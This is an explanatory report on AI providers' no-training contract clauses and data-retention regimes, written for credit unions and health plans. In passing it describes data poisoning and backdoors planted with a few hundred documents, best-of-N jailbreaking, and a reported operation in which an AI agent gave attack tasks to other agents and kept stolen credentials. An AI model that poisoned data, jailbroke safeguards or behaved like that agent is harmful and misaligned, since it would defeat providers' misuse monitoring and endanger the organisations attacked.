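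One edited page in the document store might be enough to change the chatbot's answers, so the credit union should treat permission to edit these documents much as it treats permission to edit its website. If someone does plant a false number, a log of changes will help staff find and undo it.

If 20 of the 400 employees each paste one member's file a week into a personal account that allows training, about 1,000 files a year become available for training. This is mainly a confidentiality problem because the employees aren't trying to corrupt the model, but their mistakes can also get into the training data. A ban is unlikely to work unless staff also have a suitable approved tool.

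### What official guidance asks for

Official guidance also separates confidentiality from model reliability. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's 2025 taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, classifies attacks by the attacker's aim. It puts attacks that reveal training data in a different category from those that make a model misbehave, and lists different defences for each. The taxonomy is voluntary and doesn't tell organisations what to put in their contracts.

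In May 2025, the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI published *AI Data Security* with agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance covers three risks with the data that organisations use to train and run AI systems: it may come from unreliable suppliers, be maliciously altered, or gradually stop matching real conditions. The agencies recommend recording where data came from, using digital signatures to detect changes, restricting access and deleting data securely. A credit union can apply most of this to its fine-tuning set and document store, but has no way to apply it to the provider's training data.

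The US health privacy rules, HIPAA, are stricter about vendors. A health plan must have a contract with any company that handles patients' information on its behalf, and the contract must limit how the company uses that information. It generally can't allow a use that HIPAA would forbid the plan itself. When the contract ends, the company must return or destroy the information if feasible. With current unlearning methods, that may not be feasible for anything a model has already learned. The contract can also permit the company to remove identifying details, and HIPAA then no longer applies to the data. A health plan that wants to prevent all training therefore needs a no-training term that also covers de-identified data.

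Under the National Credit Union Administration's guidelines on protecting member information, credit unions should choose vendors carefully, require them by contract to keep the information secure, and monitor them where the credit union's own risk assessment calls for it. Separate financial privacy rules restrict what a vendor can do with information it received to provide a service. These rules are older than today's language models and don't mention training. A vendor could meet every security requirement in its contract and still believe it may train on members' conversations, so a credit union should address training explicitly in the contract.

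## What no-training clauses promise and what they leave out

The main providers include a no-training clause in their standard business contracts, so a credit union rarely has to write its own. The clause is usually a sentence or two long, and small differences in its wording matter. Most of the exceptions are in other documents, some of which override the clause.

### The clauses and their dates

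In section 4.2 of its Services Agreement, OpenAI promises to use customer content only as necessary to provide the service, comply with the law, enforce its policies and prevent abuse. It also promises not to use that content "to develop or improve the Services, unless Customer explicitly agrees to such use".

That wording comes from a version that took effect on 31 May 2025, as the forum post *New OpenAI Services Agreement* announced. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that archives companies' terms, reports that a newer version replaced it on 1 January 2026. The clause did not change, and ConductAtlas' *No Use of Customer Content for Training* reproduces the same two sentences from a July 2026 copy. The agreement still had its January date when ConductAtlas last archived it in October. The exception for customers who agree is newer than the promise, since OpenAI's *Business terms* (2023) did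 not include it.

The clause in Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* is shorter: "Anthropic may not train models on Customer Content from Services." These terms date from 17 June 2025, and ConductAtlas had recorded no change to them by October 2026.

The large cloud companies made similar promises in their 2025 terms, with different limits. Google Cloud promised not to train or fine-tune AI models on customer data without the customer's permission or instruction. Microsoft's promise covered generative foundation models but did not mention smaller models. Amazon's terms varied by product. It did not train on prompts and replies sent through Bedrock, its service for running language models. But it could use content from several older AI services, including its speech-to-text service Transcribe, to improve them unless the customer set an opt-out policy. A health plan that transcribed its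 calls with Transcribe and summarised them on Bedrock would have had to opt out only for the transcription. All three companies revise their terms often, so a customer should check the terms in force when it signs.

OpenAI has stricter terms for government customers, approved on 30 April 2026 by the General Services Administration, the US government's purchasing agency. OpenAI also promises in these terms not to use customer content to train any models, "or otherwise for commercial advantage", unless the customer explicitly agrees.

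| Terms | Version | What the provider may not do without the customer's agreement |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, standard | 1 January 2026 | Use customer content to develop or improve its business services |
| OpenAI, public sector | Approved 30 April 2026 | The same, and also train any models or gain any other commercial advantage |
| Anthropic | 17 June 2025 | Train models on customer content |
| Google Cloud | 2025 | Train or fine-tune AI models on customer data |
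| Microsoft | 2025 | Train generative foundation models on customer data |
| Amazon Bedrock | 2025 | Train models on prompts and replies |

### Contract clauses and web pages

Providers also describe their training policies on web pages, usually in friendlier language. OpenAI, for example, tells business customers on its enterprise privacy page that it does not train on their data "by default". Such a page helps readers learn how a product works, but it may not be part of the contract.

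Under both OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms, the written agreement and the documents it incorporates are the whole agreement. OpenAI incorporates its service terms, its usage policies and its sharing and publication policy, but not its privacy page. A customer could still argue that the page counts, because OpenAI warrants that its services will materially match its documentation, which it defines to include publicly available documentation. Whether a privacy page is "documentation" in this sense is open to dispute, so a customer should rely on the no-training clause where it can.

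Anthropic's contracts and web pages sometimes differ. In its Claude Code documentation, Anthropic promises commercial customers that it won't train "generative models" on their code or prompts. The contract covers all models, so it protects the customer more. For the Development Partner Program, through which customers can choose to share data with Anthropic, the web page is more reassuring than the contract. *About the Development Partner Program* describes sharing Claude Code sessions, but under the *Service Specific Terms*, a customer that switches the programme on lets Anthropic use any data the customer submits to the services, including to train models. The Service Specific Terms also take precedence over the main contract if the two conflict.

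### "Develop or improve" compared with "train"

OpenAI's contract defines "Services" as its services for businesses, enterprises and developers. Under a literal reading, using a credit union's conversations to train a consumer-only model would not "develop or improve the Services", because the consumer product isn't one of them.

The first promise in section 4.2 covers most of this gap. Training a consumer model isn't necessary for any of the four permitted purposes, so it would still break the contract. A customer that quotes only the second promise, which is better known, leaves out this stronger protection.

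The public-sector wording removes the doubt by mentioning model training explicitly. A private customer that negotiates a signed order form could ask for the same wording there, since the order form takes precedence over the rest of OpenAI's agreement.

Anthropic's clause, by contrast, covers every kind of model for any product but bars only training. If Anthropic's staff ran a health plan's questions through two unreleased models and launched the one that answered better, they would have used customer content to develop a product without training on it.

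Anthropic's confidentiality clause probably rules this out. The contract classes customer content as the customer's confidential information, which Anthropic may use only to exercise its rights and carry out its obligations under the contract. The same clause helps if a provider strips the names from conversations, or has a model summarise them, and then trains on the result. Even if the provider claims the result is no longer customer content, producing it would already be a use of confidential information.

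OpenAI's promises cover these cases more directly because they restrict any "use" of content. Its data processing addendum (OpenAI, 2025) also sets conditions for handling de-identified personal data when a customer has permitted or instructed it. An arbitrator could reject any of these readings, which is another reason for a health plan's no-training term to name de-identified data.

### What counts as customer content

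OpenAI and Anthropic both define customer content as inputs and outputs. Inputs include messages from the customer's own users, so a credit union member's message counts even though she has no business contract with the provider. Inputs also include everything the credit union's software adds to the prompt, such as her loan balance or a passage from a policy manual. Outputs are the model's replies.

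The protection applies only to content sent through the service. If the credit union also publishes its policy manual on its website, a provider can collect it from there. OpenAI also specifies that responses generated for other users don't belong to the customer, even if they are similar to the customer's own.

Business terms don't always apply when someone signs in with a work account. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, exclude OpenAI Academy, a free learning site and community, from the business agreement even when someone signs in with a workspace account. OpenAI's general terms of use apply instead, and they let OpenAI use content to develop and improve its services, according to an excerpt collected by ConductAtlas (2026). If an employee posts a real loan conversation there as an example, section 4.2 doesn't cover the posted copy.

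The contracts also leave unclear how long the promise lasts after a customer leaves. Each lists the sections that continue after termination, and neither list includes the no-training clause. Anthropic's list includes confidentiality and any term that must survive to serve its purpose. A former customer could reasonably argue that the no-training clause is such a term, since Anthropic could otherwise wait for the contract to end and then train on the customer's data. OpenAI's standard list also omits confidentiality, although its public-sector version adds it. However, OpenAI commits to deleting customer content within 30 days of termination, with some exceptions, so little should be left to train on.

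### Settings that reverse the promise

"By default" means someone can change the setting. ConductAtlas points out that section 4.2 doesn't specify how a customer gives explicit agreement. OpenAI's data processing addendum, which covers only personal data, treats choices made through its configuration tools as the customer's documented instructions. An administrator's click could therefore count as the whole organisation's agreement, even if its privacy officer didn't know about it.

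According to OpenAI's *Sharing feedback, evaluation and fine-tuning data, and API inputs and outputs*, all data-sharing settings are off by default, and only an organisation's owners can switch them on, for every project or for selected ones. Customers with zero data retention can't opt in, and Enterprise customers can't share their general inputs and outputs.

OpenAI rewards customers for sharing. Some qualify for free daily usage on the traffic they share: up to 1 million tokens on larger models and 10 million on smaller ones, or a quarter of those amounts for accounts in the lower usage tiers. Suppose a credit union's chatbot runs on one of the larger models and handles 120,000 conversations a year at 3,000 tokens each. Its average daily use is:

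120,000 × 3,000 / 365 ≈ 986,000 tokens

If the credit union qualified for the full allowance, it could run the chatbot almost entirely for free by changing one setting, which would let OpenAI train on its members' conversations. OpenAI asks customers not to share sensitive or confidential information this way, and customers confirm that they have permission to share the data they provide. So if an IT manager turns on sharing to save money, the credit union is responsible for the mistake.

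Under the Gemini API's 2025 terms, Google could use prompts and responses from unpaid use to improve its products, and human reviewers could read them. Google did not use data from paid accounts that way. Users in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK got the paid data terms even for free use. Google told developers not to send personal or confidential information through the unpaid service. The risk is greatest before a project has a budget. A developer at an American health plan might use a free key to test a prototype on real patient questions, months before anyone reviews a contract.

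Participants in Anthropic's Development Partner Program may also share other people's data, because coding sessions can contain much more than code. Suppose a health plan joins to help improve Claude Code. One of its programmers asks Claude Code to find a bug in the claims system, and Claude Code opens a file of real claims to reproduce the error. The patients' records are now part of a session that Anthropic may train on. Under Anthropic's terms, the health plan's agreement would cover the session, but the health plan may have had no right to share the records.

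### Whether a rating includes the conversation

OpenAI and Anthropic are both allowed to use customers' feedback freely. OpenAI's contract gives it the right to "use and exploit Feedback without restriction or compensation", but defines feedback only as any feedback the customer provides about the services. A written suggestion for a new feature clearly qualifies, but it is less clear whether a thumbs-up makes the conversation above it count as feedback.

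According to Anthropic's policy page, a rating in a commercial product lets Anthropic store the whole conversation and train on it, just as in consumer products. Owners of Team and Enterprise accounts can remove the rating buttons with the "Rate chats" setting.

If a loan officer pastes a member's bankruptcy papers into Claude and clicks thumbs up because she likes the summary, Anthropic can then train on the papers.

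It's debatable whether the contract allows this. Anthropic could argue that the conversation became feedback when the loan officer rated it. The credit union could reply that the conversation is still customer content, and that the clause barring training on such content has no exception for ratings. The contract also describes feedback as something the customer provides "in its sole discretion", and the customer is the credit union, not one employee. The credit union's reading seems to fit the text better. However, the credit union left the rating buttons on, and Anthropic explains on its page what they do. It would be easier for the credit union to avoid the dispute by switching them off.

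For OpenAI's API customers, the thumbs-down button in the Playground appears only if an owner has enabled it. A user who clicks it can then choose to share the feedback and the conversation up to that point, including any uploaded files. OpenAI describes automatic sharing of rated conversations only for its consumer products, not for ChatGPT Business or Enterprise.

When a member clicks a rating button on a credit union's own website, the rating goes to the credit union's software, and the provider receives it only if the credit union passes it on. The ratings most likely to expose member data are therefore those that employees give inside the provider's own apps.

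### Flagged messages and safety classifiers

OpenAI is allowed to use customer content to prevent abuse, among other purposes. Preventing abuse could plausibly include training a classifier, a model that sorts messages into categories such as "fraud" and "not fraud".

Suppose a member tells her credit union's chatbot that her nephew took out a loan in her name, and asks how he could have done it. OpenAI's systems flag the message as possible fraud. OpenAI could argue that training a better fraud classifier on flagged messages is necessary to prevent abuse. The credit union could answer that the classifier is part of the software behind the service, so training it improves the service and requires explicit agreement. The standard contract doesn't settle the question. The public-sector version favours the customer because it bars training "any models", with no exception for safety models.

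Anthropic's contract also favours the customer, since its no-training clause covers models and a classifier is a model. Anthropic's policy for consumer chats lets it train its Safeguards team's models on flagged conversations, but its commercial terms contain nothing similar. For models it designates "Covered Models", Anthropic may keep commercial customers' inputs and outputs and perform safety reviews on them, but reading "reviews" to include training would be a stretch. Still, the documentation for Claude Code mentions only generative models, so a customer that cares about classifiers should ask Anthropic directly.

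Training a classifier threatens confidentiality less than training a chatbot does, because a classifier returns only a label or a score and won't reproduce the member's message for a stranger. But if the provider mistakenly labels her message as fraud, the classifier may become more likely to flag other victims who ask for help.

### Metadata and usage data

No-training clauses cover inputs and outputs, but providers also collect data about how customers use the service. In an addendum for government customers, OpenAI defines "System Data" to include account details, user profiles, usage statistics, billing information and support requests that don't contain customer content. The addendum excludes this data from OpenAI's promise to keep customer content in the United States. Section 4.2 doesn't cover it either, because it applies only to customer content. Privacy law and the data processing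 addendum may still limit the use of System Data that identifies a person.

Google Cloud has a similar category called "Service Data". According to an excerpt from ConductAtlas, Google says it evaluates this data to improve its cloud services.

Most of this information is fairly harmless. A provider could learn that a credit union's chatbot is busiest on the first of the month and use that to plan its computing capacity. A label such as "asked about addiction treatment" is more sensitive, even though it doesn't repeat the patient's words. A provider that creates such labels by analysing conversations has used customer content, so OpenAI would need to show that the analysis served one of its four permitted purposes. But OpenAI could argue that the resulting label is metadata, and the standard agreement has no rule about information derived from content.

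Support requests can also contain member data, for example when an employee reports a wrong answer and pastes in the whole conversation. Under OpenAI's government definition, that conversation doesn't become System Data just because it is in a support request. Anthropic treats bug reports like ratings, and its policy page allows it to train on chats that a customer reports. Employees should therefore reproduce the problem with invented details before they report it.

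### Custom models, shared GPTs and previews

A strict ban on training would prevent a customer from fine-tuning its own model, so providers make an exception. Anthropic treats the customer's fine-tuning data as customer content and allows training on it only for that customer's use of the fine-tuning service. The public-sector version of OpenAI's clause has a similar exception for fine-tuning and for embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning and help software search documents.

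The exception depends on who the customer is. If a software company serves 50 credit unions and holds the contract with the provider, the company is the customer. It could fine-tune one model on all 50 credit unions' conversations without the provider breaking its promise. A credit union can prevent this only through its contract with the software company.

The customer can also give up the protection for its fine-tuning data. OpenAI lets owners share this data through the same data-sharing page, and charges less to use models made by reinforcement fine-tuning if the customer has shared the data.

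GPTs are custom versions of ChatGPT that users build from instructions and uploaded material. When someone shares a GPT, OpenAI's service terms give the company an irrevocable licence to use, test, store, copy and modify it, including the uploaded material. These terms override the main agreement where they conflict. The licence seems to be mostly about running and distributing the GPT, and it doesn't mention training. But a credit union shouldn't put member records in a GPT it shares, because the word "use" is broad and the licence can't be withdrawn.

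Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's terms for beta features permit training on customer content. However, OpenAI warns in its contract that beta services have not had the same security measures and auditing as its other services, and its service terms offer no warranty that content in beta services will be secure. A health plan trying out a new voice feature should use made-up patient data until the feature leaves beta.

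### No promise that the training data was clean

A no-training clause covers only the customer's own data. Any promise about the rest of the training data would probably appear in the provider's warranties.

Anthropic warrants only that it has the authority to enter into the contract and that doing so won't violate its corporate rules. Otherwise, it provides its services and outputs "as is" and specifically disclaims any promise that they are accurate, complete or error-free.

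OpenAI offers slightly more, because it warrants that its services will work materially as its documentation describes. If a backdoor made a model ignore a documented control, a customer might be able to claim a breach of warranty. But the customer would have to show that the service departed from its documentation, not just that the training data was bad. A model that confidently gave the wrong late fee would probably not qualify, since OpenAI disclaims accuracy and makes the customer responsible for checking outputs. The public-sector version gives government customers a stronger promise about their own data, but it has the same warranty and disclaimer and makes no promise about the data that went into the model.

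The standard terms of Google Cloud, Microsoft and Amazon in 2025 did not promise clean training data. Google warranted that it had the authority to enter the agreement and would comply with the law, Microsoft warranted that its online services would meet service levels such as uptime, and Amazon provided its services "as is".

Anthropic accepts some responsibility for its training data, but only for intellectual property claims. It will defend a paying customer against claims that the customer's use of the service infringes someone's rights, expressly including claims about the data used to train the model. If a publisher sued a credit union because Claude was trained on the publisher's books, Anthropic would defend the credit union, subject to some exclusions. This protection wouldn't apply if a credit union member lost money because a poisoned model gave her a fraudster's phone number.

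Both contracts require customers to warrant that they have the rights and permissions needed to submit their inputs. A credit union therefore makes this legal promise about every loan file it sends. The provider makes no comparable promise about the quality of the text used to train the model.

Providers understandably don't guarantee that their training data is clean, because they couldn't verify it. Souly and colleagues needed only 250 documents to plant a backdoor, and no provider can inspect every one of the billions of pages in a training set.

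A provider could make narrower promises, such as keeping records of where its training data came from, screening that data for known attacks, and telling customers if it later finds that a model they use was poisoned. Neither OpenAI's agreement nor Anthropic's commercial terms require the company to tell customers about poisoned training data. OpenAI's data processing addendum does require it to report personal data breaches, but only when a security failure affects personal data that OpenAI handles for the customer. If someone poisoned a web page that OpenAI then trained on, that clause would not require OpenAI to report it, because the customer's data would be untouched.

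## The difference between not training on data and not keeping it

A health plan that asks a provider to keep its patients' data private could be asking for any of four promises:

- The provider won't train models on the data.
- It won't store the data after answering a request.
- Its staff won't read the data.
- It has no technical means of reading the data.

A provider that promises not to train on user data may still keep it, as *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* points out. Suppose a patient tells the plan's chatbot that he has started drinking again, and asks whether he can mix alcohol with his new prescription. The provider stores the exchange for 30 days. Its safety software flags the message as possible self-harm, and a reviewer at the provider reads it. Nobody trains on the exchange, so the provider has kept its promise, even though a stranger now knows about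 the patient's drinking and the provider still has a copy of what he wrote.

### How stored data could still reach training

A provider that has deleted a message can't copy it into a training set later. If it stores the message, the customer depends on the provider to keep the log and the training data apart. Take a credit union whose chatbot handles 120,000 conversations a year. With a 30-day log, the number in storage at any time is about:

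120,000 × 30 / 365 ≈ 9,900

The simplest way for retained data to reach training is by mistake. An engineer might copy a log without removing the business accounts, or a software fault might label a business account as a consumer one. Either mistake would breach the no-training term, but the term can't prevent it, and the credit union might never find out.

The provider could also change its terms. Anthropic changed its consumer terms in 2025, although only for new and resumed chats. A business contract is harder to change without the customer's agreement. Regular deletion also limits the damage, because the provider can't apply new terms to conversations it has already deleted.

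Finally, someone could steal the log. A thief has made no promise to the credit union and could train a model on the conversations or publish them. Any company that collects text from the web might then train on the published conversations without knowing where they came from.

### Standard logs and zero data retention

By default, OpenAI keeps API customers' prompts and replies in an abuse-monitoring log for up to 30 days. Customers who want less storage can apply for one of two controls, subject to OpenAI's approval. Modified Abuse Monitoring keeps prompts and replies out of the log but lets the customer keep using features that store data for other reasons. Zero data retention (ZDR) also keeps them out of the log, and it overrides the setting that lets a customer's software save a reply on OpenAI's servers.

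Even with ZDR, OpenAI stores some content:

- uploaded files, saved conversations, document stores and fine-tuning data, until the customer deletes them;
- an encrypted cache of recent prompts, for up to 24 hours;
- spoken replies, for an hour;
- replies that the model prepares in the background, for about ten minutes;
- images that its software flags as possible child sexual abuse material, which staff review.

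The short-lived copies matter little compared with the files and document stores, which a customer can easily forget. If a credit union fine-tunes a private model on 5,000 conversations with members, OpenAI keeps those conversations until somebody deletes them, even if the chatbot runs under ZDR.

*API and data retention* lists similar gaps in Anthropic's ZDR. Anthropic keeps batch jobs for 29 days, data from its code-execution tool for up to 30 days, and uploaded files until they expire or the customer deletes them. It generally doesn't block ZDR customers from using these features, so a programmer could move member data outside the arrangement without seeing an error. The chat apps in Claude's Team and Enterprise plans aren't eligible for ZDR, so what a loan officer types into the Claude app isn't covered, even if the credit union's chatbot is.

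Anthropic may also keep content that its safety systems flag for up to two years, with or without ZDR. If it flagged 1% of the credit union's conversations (an invented rate) and kept them for the full two years, it would eventually hold about 2,400. Under ZDR, Anthropic also keeps the results of its safety classifiers, which could show that a message raised a concern without repeating its words.

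Health plans don't necessarily need ZDR, because Anthropic also offers them a "HIPAA-ready" setup that allows it to store patients' data, with encryption, access controls and audit logs. This setup is stricter than ZDR in one respect, because the API rejects most requests that use a feature the setup doesn't cover.

OpenAI can also withdraw ZDR from particular customers for particular models, after giving them written notice, and replace it with Private Retention or Safety Retention. Under Private Retention, OpenAI keeps content in encrypted logs on its own servers, and staff can't review it unless the law requires them to. Under Safety Retention, OpenAI may keep content that its classifiers flag as a possible violation, and staff may read it. OpenAI can impose Safety Retention only if it is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks, but it has set no such condition for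 Private Retention. A credit union that has told its members "our AI provider stores nothing" should therefore have a plan for responding to a notice, such as switching to another model.

### The order to preserve ChatGPT logs

A court can also override a provider's deletion schedule. On 13 May 2025, in The New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI, a magistrate judge in New York ordered the company to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including those from chats that users had erased.

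The order covered ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team accounts, and API customers without ZDR. It didn't cover ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu or API customers using ZDR. According to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, OpenAI said the order didn't affect ZDR customers because OpenAI had never had their data. OpenAI's duty to save new logs ended on 26 September 2025, but it still had to keep the logs it had already saved for the case.

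For a credit union on the standard API, the order turned a 30-day log into one of more than five months. OpenAI would have had to save everything in the log on 13 May and everything added over the next 136 days. At 120,000 conversations a year, that is about 55,000 member conversations instead of 9,900. The order didn't allow OpenAI to train on any of them, so the no-training promise stayed intact, but that promise couldn't stop a court from making OpenAI keep them.

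### Anthropic's 30-day rule

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic began requiring 30-day data retention for two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on every platform that offers them. Anthropic calls models under this rule Covered Models. Fable and Mythos share one underlying model, but Fable has extra safeguards and is generally available, while only approved partners can use Mythos.

Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* describes the rule as overriding earlier zero data retention (ZDR) agreements. In practice, customers could keep ZDR for older models but had to turn retention on to use the new ones. Anthropic's *Turn on data retention for a Workspace* explains that an administrator can turn it on for a single workspace, which is a separate area of the customer's account, after accepting extra contract terms. The change affects only later requests, and other workspaces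 keep ZDR. A credit union could therefore use Fable to write software in one workspace while its members' chatbot ran an older model under ZDR in another.

Anthropic promised not to train new Claude models on the retained data, but it has loosened its wording on when staff may read that data. In June, *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* allowed staff to read a conversation only if it had been flagged for potential serious harm or the customer had requested a review in writing. The current version of the article, *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, gives a flag for potential harm only as an example of when staff may read a conversation. In both versions, Anthropic limits access to a small group of approved reviewers and promises to log every access. The newer wording could allow more reviews, though Anthropic may not have changed what its reviewers do.

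Many businesses declined to use Fable 5, and the ARC Prize Foundation would not send it unpublished test questions. In September, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia, Palantir, and others restrict advanced AI model usage over privacy concerns* cited a report from The Information that some large companies had limited which models their employees could use, and for which tasks. Some of these companies feared that providers would train on their intellectual property. Anthropic's rule didn't change its no-training promise, but customers that can't see what happens to a stored log may not find the promise very reassuring.

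### The arguments for and against retention

Anthropic's main argument is that some attacks are visible only across many requests. One example is best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request and hopes that one gets through. If each version has a 1% chance and the chances are independent, the probability that at least one of 300 succeeds is:

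1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95, or 95%

If someone sends 300 near-copies of the same forbidden request, software that checks each one and then deletes it has 300 separate chances to make a mistake. The repetition is easy to spot if the software can compare the requests.

Other attacks use steps that each look harmless. In Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, OpenAI's head of product policy, Aleah Houze, gives the example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access or security tools in another. Stolen passwords create a similar problem, because each request comes from a genuine customer's account and only the pattern of use is odd. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) cites an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which an AI agent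 assigned attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions.

Customers generally accepted this reasoning but objected to Anthropic holding the data, according to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. A bank that lets another company store its customers' information may have to notify those customers, change its contracts and audit the new storage system. Rules also limit who may see some information, such as legally privileged documents and drug safety reports. A bank's own staff may be cleared to read such a document when a reviewer at Anthropic isn't.

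A provider needs to compare requests over time to catch these attacks, and nobody has shown how to do that if everyone deletes everything immediately. But the provider doesn't necessarily have to hold the data, and by late 2026 both companies were offering systems in which the customer holds it.

In an August risk report quoted by Axios, Anthropic predicted that customers used to zero retention would dislike the rule. It also predicted that it could lose business if its competitors didn't adopt a similar rule, and OpenAI did not adopt one.

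### Private Safety Processing

In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (19 August 2026), OpenAI reaffirmed that eligible API customers could use its most capable models with zero data retention (ZDR). It also previewed Private Safety Processing, a system for finding patterns of misuse without letting OpenAI's staff read the content. The ZDR offer doesn't extend to consumer ChatGPT plans.

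The rollout to API customers began on 22 September, according to the consultancy Convective. In Convective's *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, the firm summarises how the ZDR version works:

1. OpenAI's software checks each exchange as it happens, as it did before.
2. If a classifier refers the exchange for a closer look, or the system picks it as part of a sample, the software encrypts the prompt and reply.
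3. It writes them to the customer's own cloud storage, where they must stay for 30 days.
4. OpenAI keeps an index showing where each record is, but no copy of it.
5. If the automated review finds a problem, OpenAI's staff learn its category and severity but don't see the text.

The customer can investigate an alert using its own records, and can choose to share them with OpenAI to appeal. If OpenAI mistakenly restricted a health plan's account over a patient's question about overdoses, the plan might have to either show OpenAI the question to prove it was innocent or accept the restriction.

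"Zero data retention" is a slightly misleading name for this, because the customer does retain data. A credit union that uses the system will have up to 30 days of selected conversations in its own storage, and must protect them like any other member records.

OpenAI promised a technical white paper for September, and its API documentation now refers customers to one. Neither the white paper nor Convective's account of the system, which is based on OpenAI's implementation guide, is independent evidence that the system works as OpenAI describes. In August, *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* noted that neither company had published an independent audit of its design.

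### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards and the rules for Fable 5.2

Bloomberg reported on Anthropic's plans the day after OpenAI's announcement, and Anthropic formally announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards on 1 September. Anthropic said it had worked on the design with more than 100 customers and a group that includes the security chiefs of the largest US banks. Eligible customers would get ZDR for Fable 5 and the new Fable 5.1 until the system was ready.

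*Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported on 23 November that business customers could now keep prompts and responses on their own servers. The system is in public beta, and Anthropic still has to add support for Microsoft's Foundry platform.

Anthropic's software looks for suspicious patterns over a rolling window of the customer's traffic, using data in the customer's cloud storage. When it finds one, it creates a "Safety Case" that contains no prompts or responses for the customer's security team. Pogorelec reports that Anthropic's staff can't review the conversations, and that Anthropic doesn't use them to train models or classifiers. Mentioning classifiers is useful because customers might otherwise have to argue about whether a no-training term covers classifiers too.

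Storage in the customer's own account, encryption with the customer's own keys and fully automated review are separate protections, and customers have to choose each one. A health plan that switched on only the storage option couldn't assume this also ruled out human review. It should also ask whether Anthropic's two-year exception for flagged content still applies, because the company's general wording covers ZDR arrangements without exempting this arrangement.

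Claude Fable 5.2 has been a Covered Model since its release on 9 November. Under Anthropic's *Covered Models*, any commercial customer can use it if Anthropic keeps prompts and replies for at least 30 days. Customers who can't accept that retention may be able to use Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, or temporary zero data retention (ZDR) while they move to those safeguards. Anthropic decides who is eligible for temporary ZDR and can change or withdraw it.

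The temporary option is also limited to a customer's "own internal business applications". A tool that summarises phone calls for a health plan's staff probably qualifies. A chatbot that members use on a credit union's website may not, so the credit union should get a written answer before it relies on ZDR for the chatbot. It can avoid the question by choosing a Claude model that isn't on the Covered Models list, since models not on the list keep their existing retention settings.

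The main arrangements now compare as follows. None of them allows training without the customer's permission.

| Arrangement | Where prompts and replies stay | Can the provider's staff read them? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, ZDR | Nowhere, apart from the exceptions above | No, except for images flagged as possible child abuse |
| OpenAI, ZDR with Private Safety Processing | Selected exchanges stay in the customer's storage for 30 days | No, with the same exception |
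| OpenAI, Private Retention | In encrypted logs on OpenAI's servers | Only if the law requires it, with the same exception |
| OpenAI, Safety Retention | Possible violations may stay on OpenAI's servers | Yes |
| Anthropic, standard rule for Covered Models | With Anthropic or the cloud platform for 30 days, or longer if flagged | Approved reviewers can, for example after a flag |
| Anthropic, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with all options on | In the customer's storage | No |

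### Data that a provider's software can still read

In every row of the table, the provider's software can read the data. The model needs unencrypted text to answer questions, and a safety monitor needs it to look for patterns. A promise that staff can't see the data is therefore weaker than a promise that the provider can't see it.

Holding the encryption keys gives a customer more control but doesn't close this gap. Anthropic's *What are customer-managed encryption keys (CMEK)* explains that the customer creates a key in its own cloud account and lets Anthropic use it. The customer's cloud provider logs every use. A credit union could check that log for unexpected activity and disable the key to cut off access to the stored data. But Anthropic's systems can use the key while it is active.

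Some newer techniques might bring providers closer to being technically unable to read the data. *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a talk by the OpenAI engineer Tetali, discusses two of them. Confidential computing runs a program in a protected part of a computer that even the machine's operator can't look inside. Remote attestation lets a customer's software check which program is running there before sending any data. With both, a credit union could confirm that its messages were going to a program that answers them and reports only safety categories, if someone it trusted had inspected the program. Tetali argues that these methods give stronger guarantees than a policy alone, but also lists unsolved difficulties, including software updates. Each update changes the program, so someone has to inspect it again.

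An organisation that needs the strictest protection available today can run an open-weight model on its own computers, so that no outside provider receives the prompts. It then has to secure the machines, watch for misuse itself and usually accept a less capable model. For a credit union's chatbot, that may be more work than the extra privacy is worth, but a health plan might choose it for a small set of especially sensitive records, such as notes from addiction treatment.

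## Software vendors and cloud platforms between the customer and the model

Many organisations never sign a contract with OpenAI or Anthropic. A credit union is more likely to buy a chatbot from a software vendor, which may in turn rent the model through a cloud platform such as Amazon's. A member's message then travels along a chain:

member → credit union → software vendor → cloud platform → provider

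Each company in the chain usually has a contract only with its neighbours. In its Service Specific Terms, Anthropic defines "Customer" as the person or organisation that has the agreement with Anthropic. If the vendor signed that agreement, Anthropic has made no direct promise to the credit union.

The provider's no-training clause also restricts only the provider. The vendor could save a copy of each conversation before passing it to Anthropic, then use the copies to train its own model to predict which members will miss a payment. Anthropic would still have kept its promise, and only the credit union's contract with the vendor could forbid this.

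The vendor also controls the provider's settings, so it could share the credit union's conversations for training through Anthropic's Development Partner Program. A promise not to store data also doesn't automatically extend to the vendor's customers. For its Covered Models, Anthropic lets only certain products built on Claude extend zero data retention to their own business customers, on terms agreed with Anthropic.

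Some vendors pass other companies' terms on to their customers. Hyland's *Third Party* (2026), a page of AI terms from a business software company, makes models supplied through Amazon Bedrock subject to Amazon's service terms and, where they apply, the model maker's. Customers should check whether such a clause gives them any right to enforce Amazon's promises, since it may only require them to follow Amazon's rules.

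### Clauses that let a vendor "improve" its products

Software contracts often let the vendor use customer data to "improve", "build" or "enhance" its products. A vendor might once have used this right to find pages that loaded slowly. PYMNTS's *Enterprise SaaS Contracts Are Secret AI Training Licenses* (2026) argues that the same words can extend to training and fine-tuning, and that most agreements signed in the past two or three years don't separate these uses.

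The vendor's argument is that training improves the product, because a chatbot trained on 100,000 past conversations answers better. A credit union could reply that it agreed to the clause before anyone sold such chatbots, and that its conversations are confidential. Either side might win, depending on the rest of the contract.

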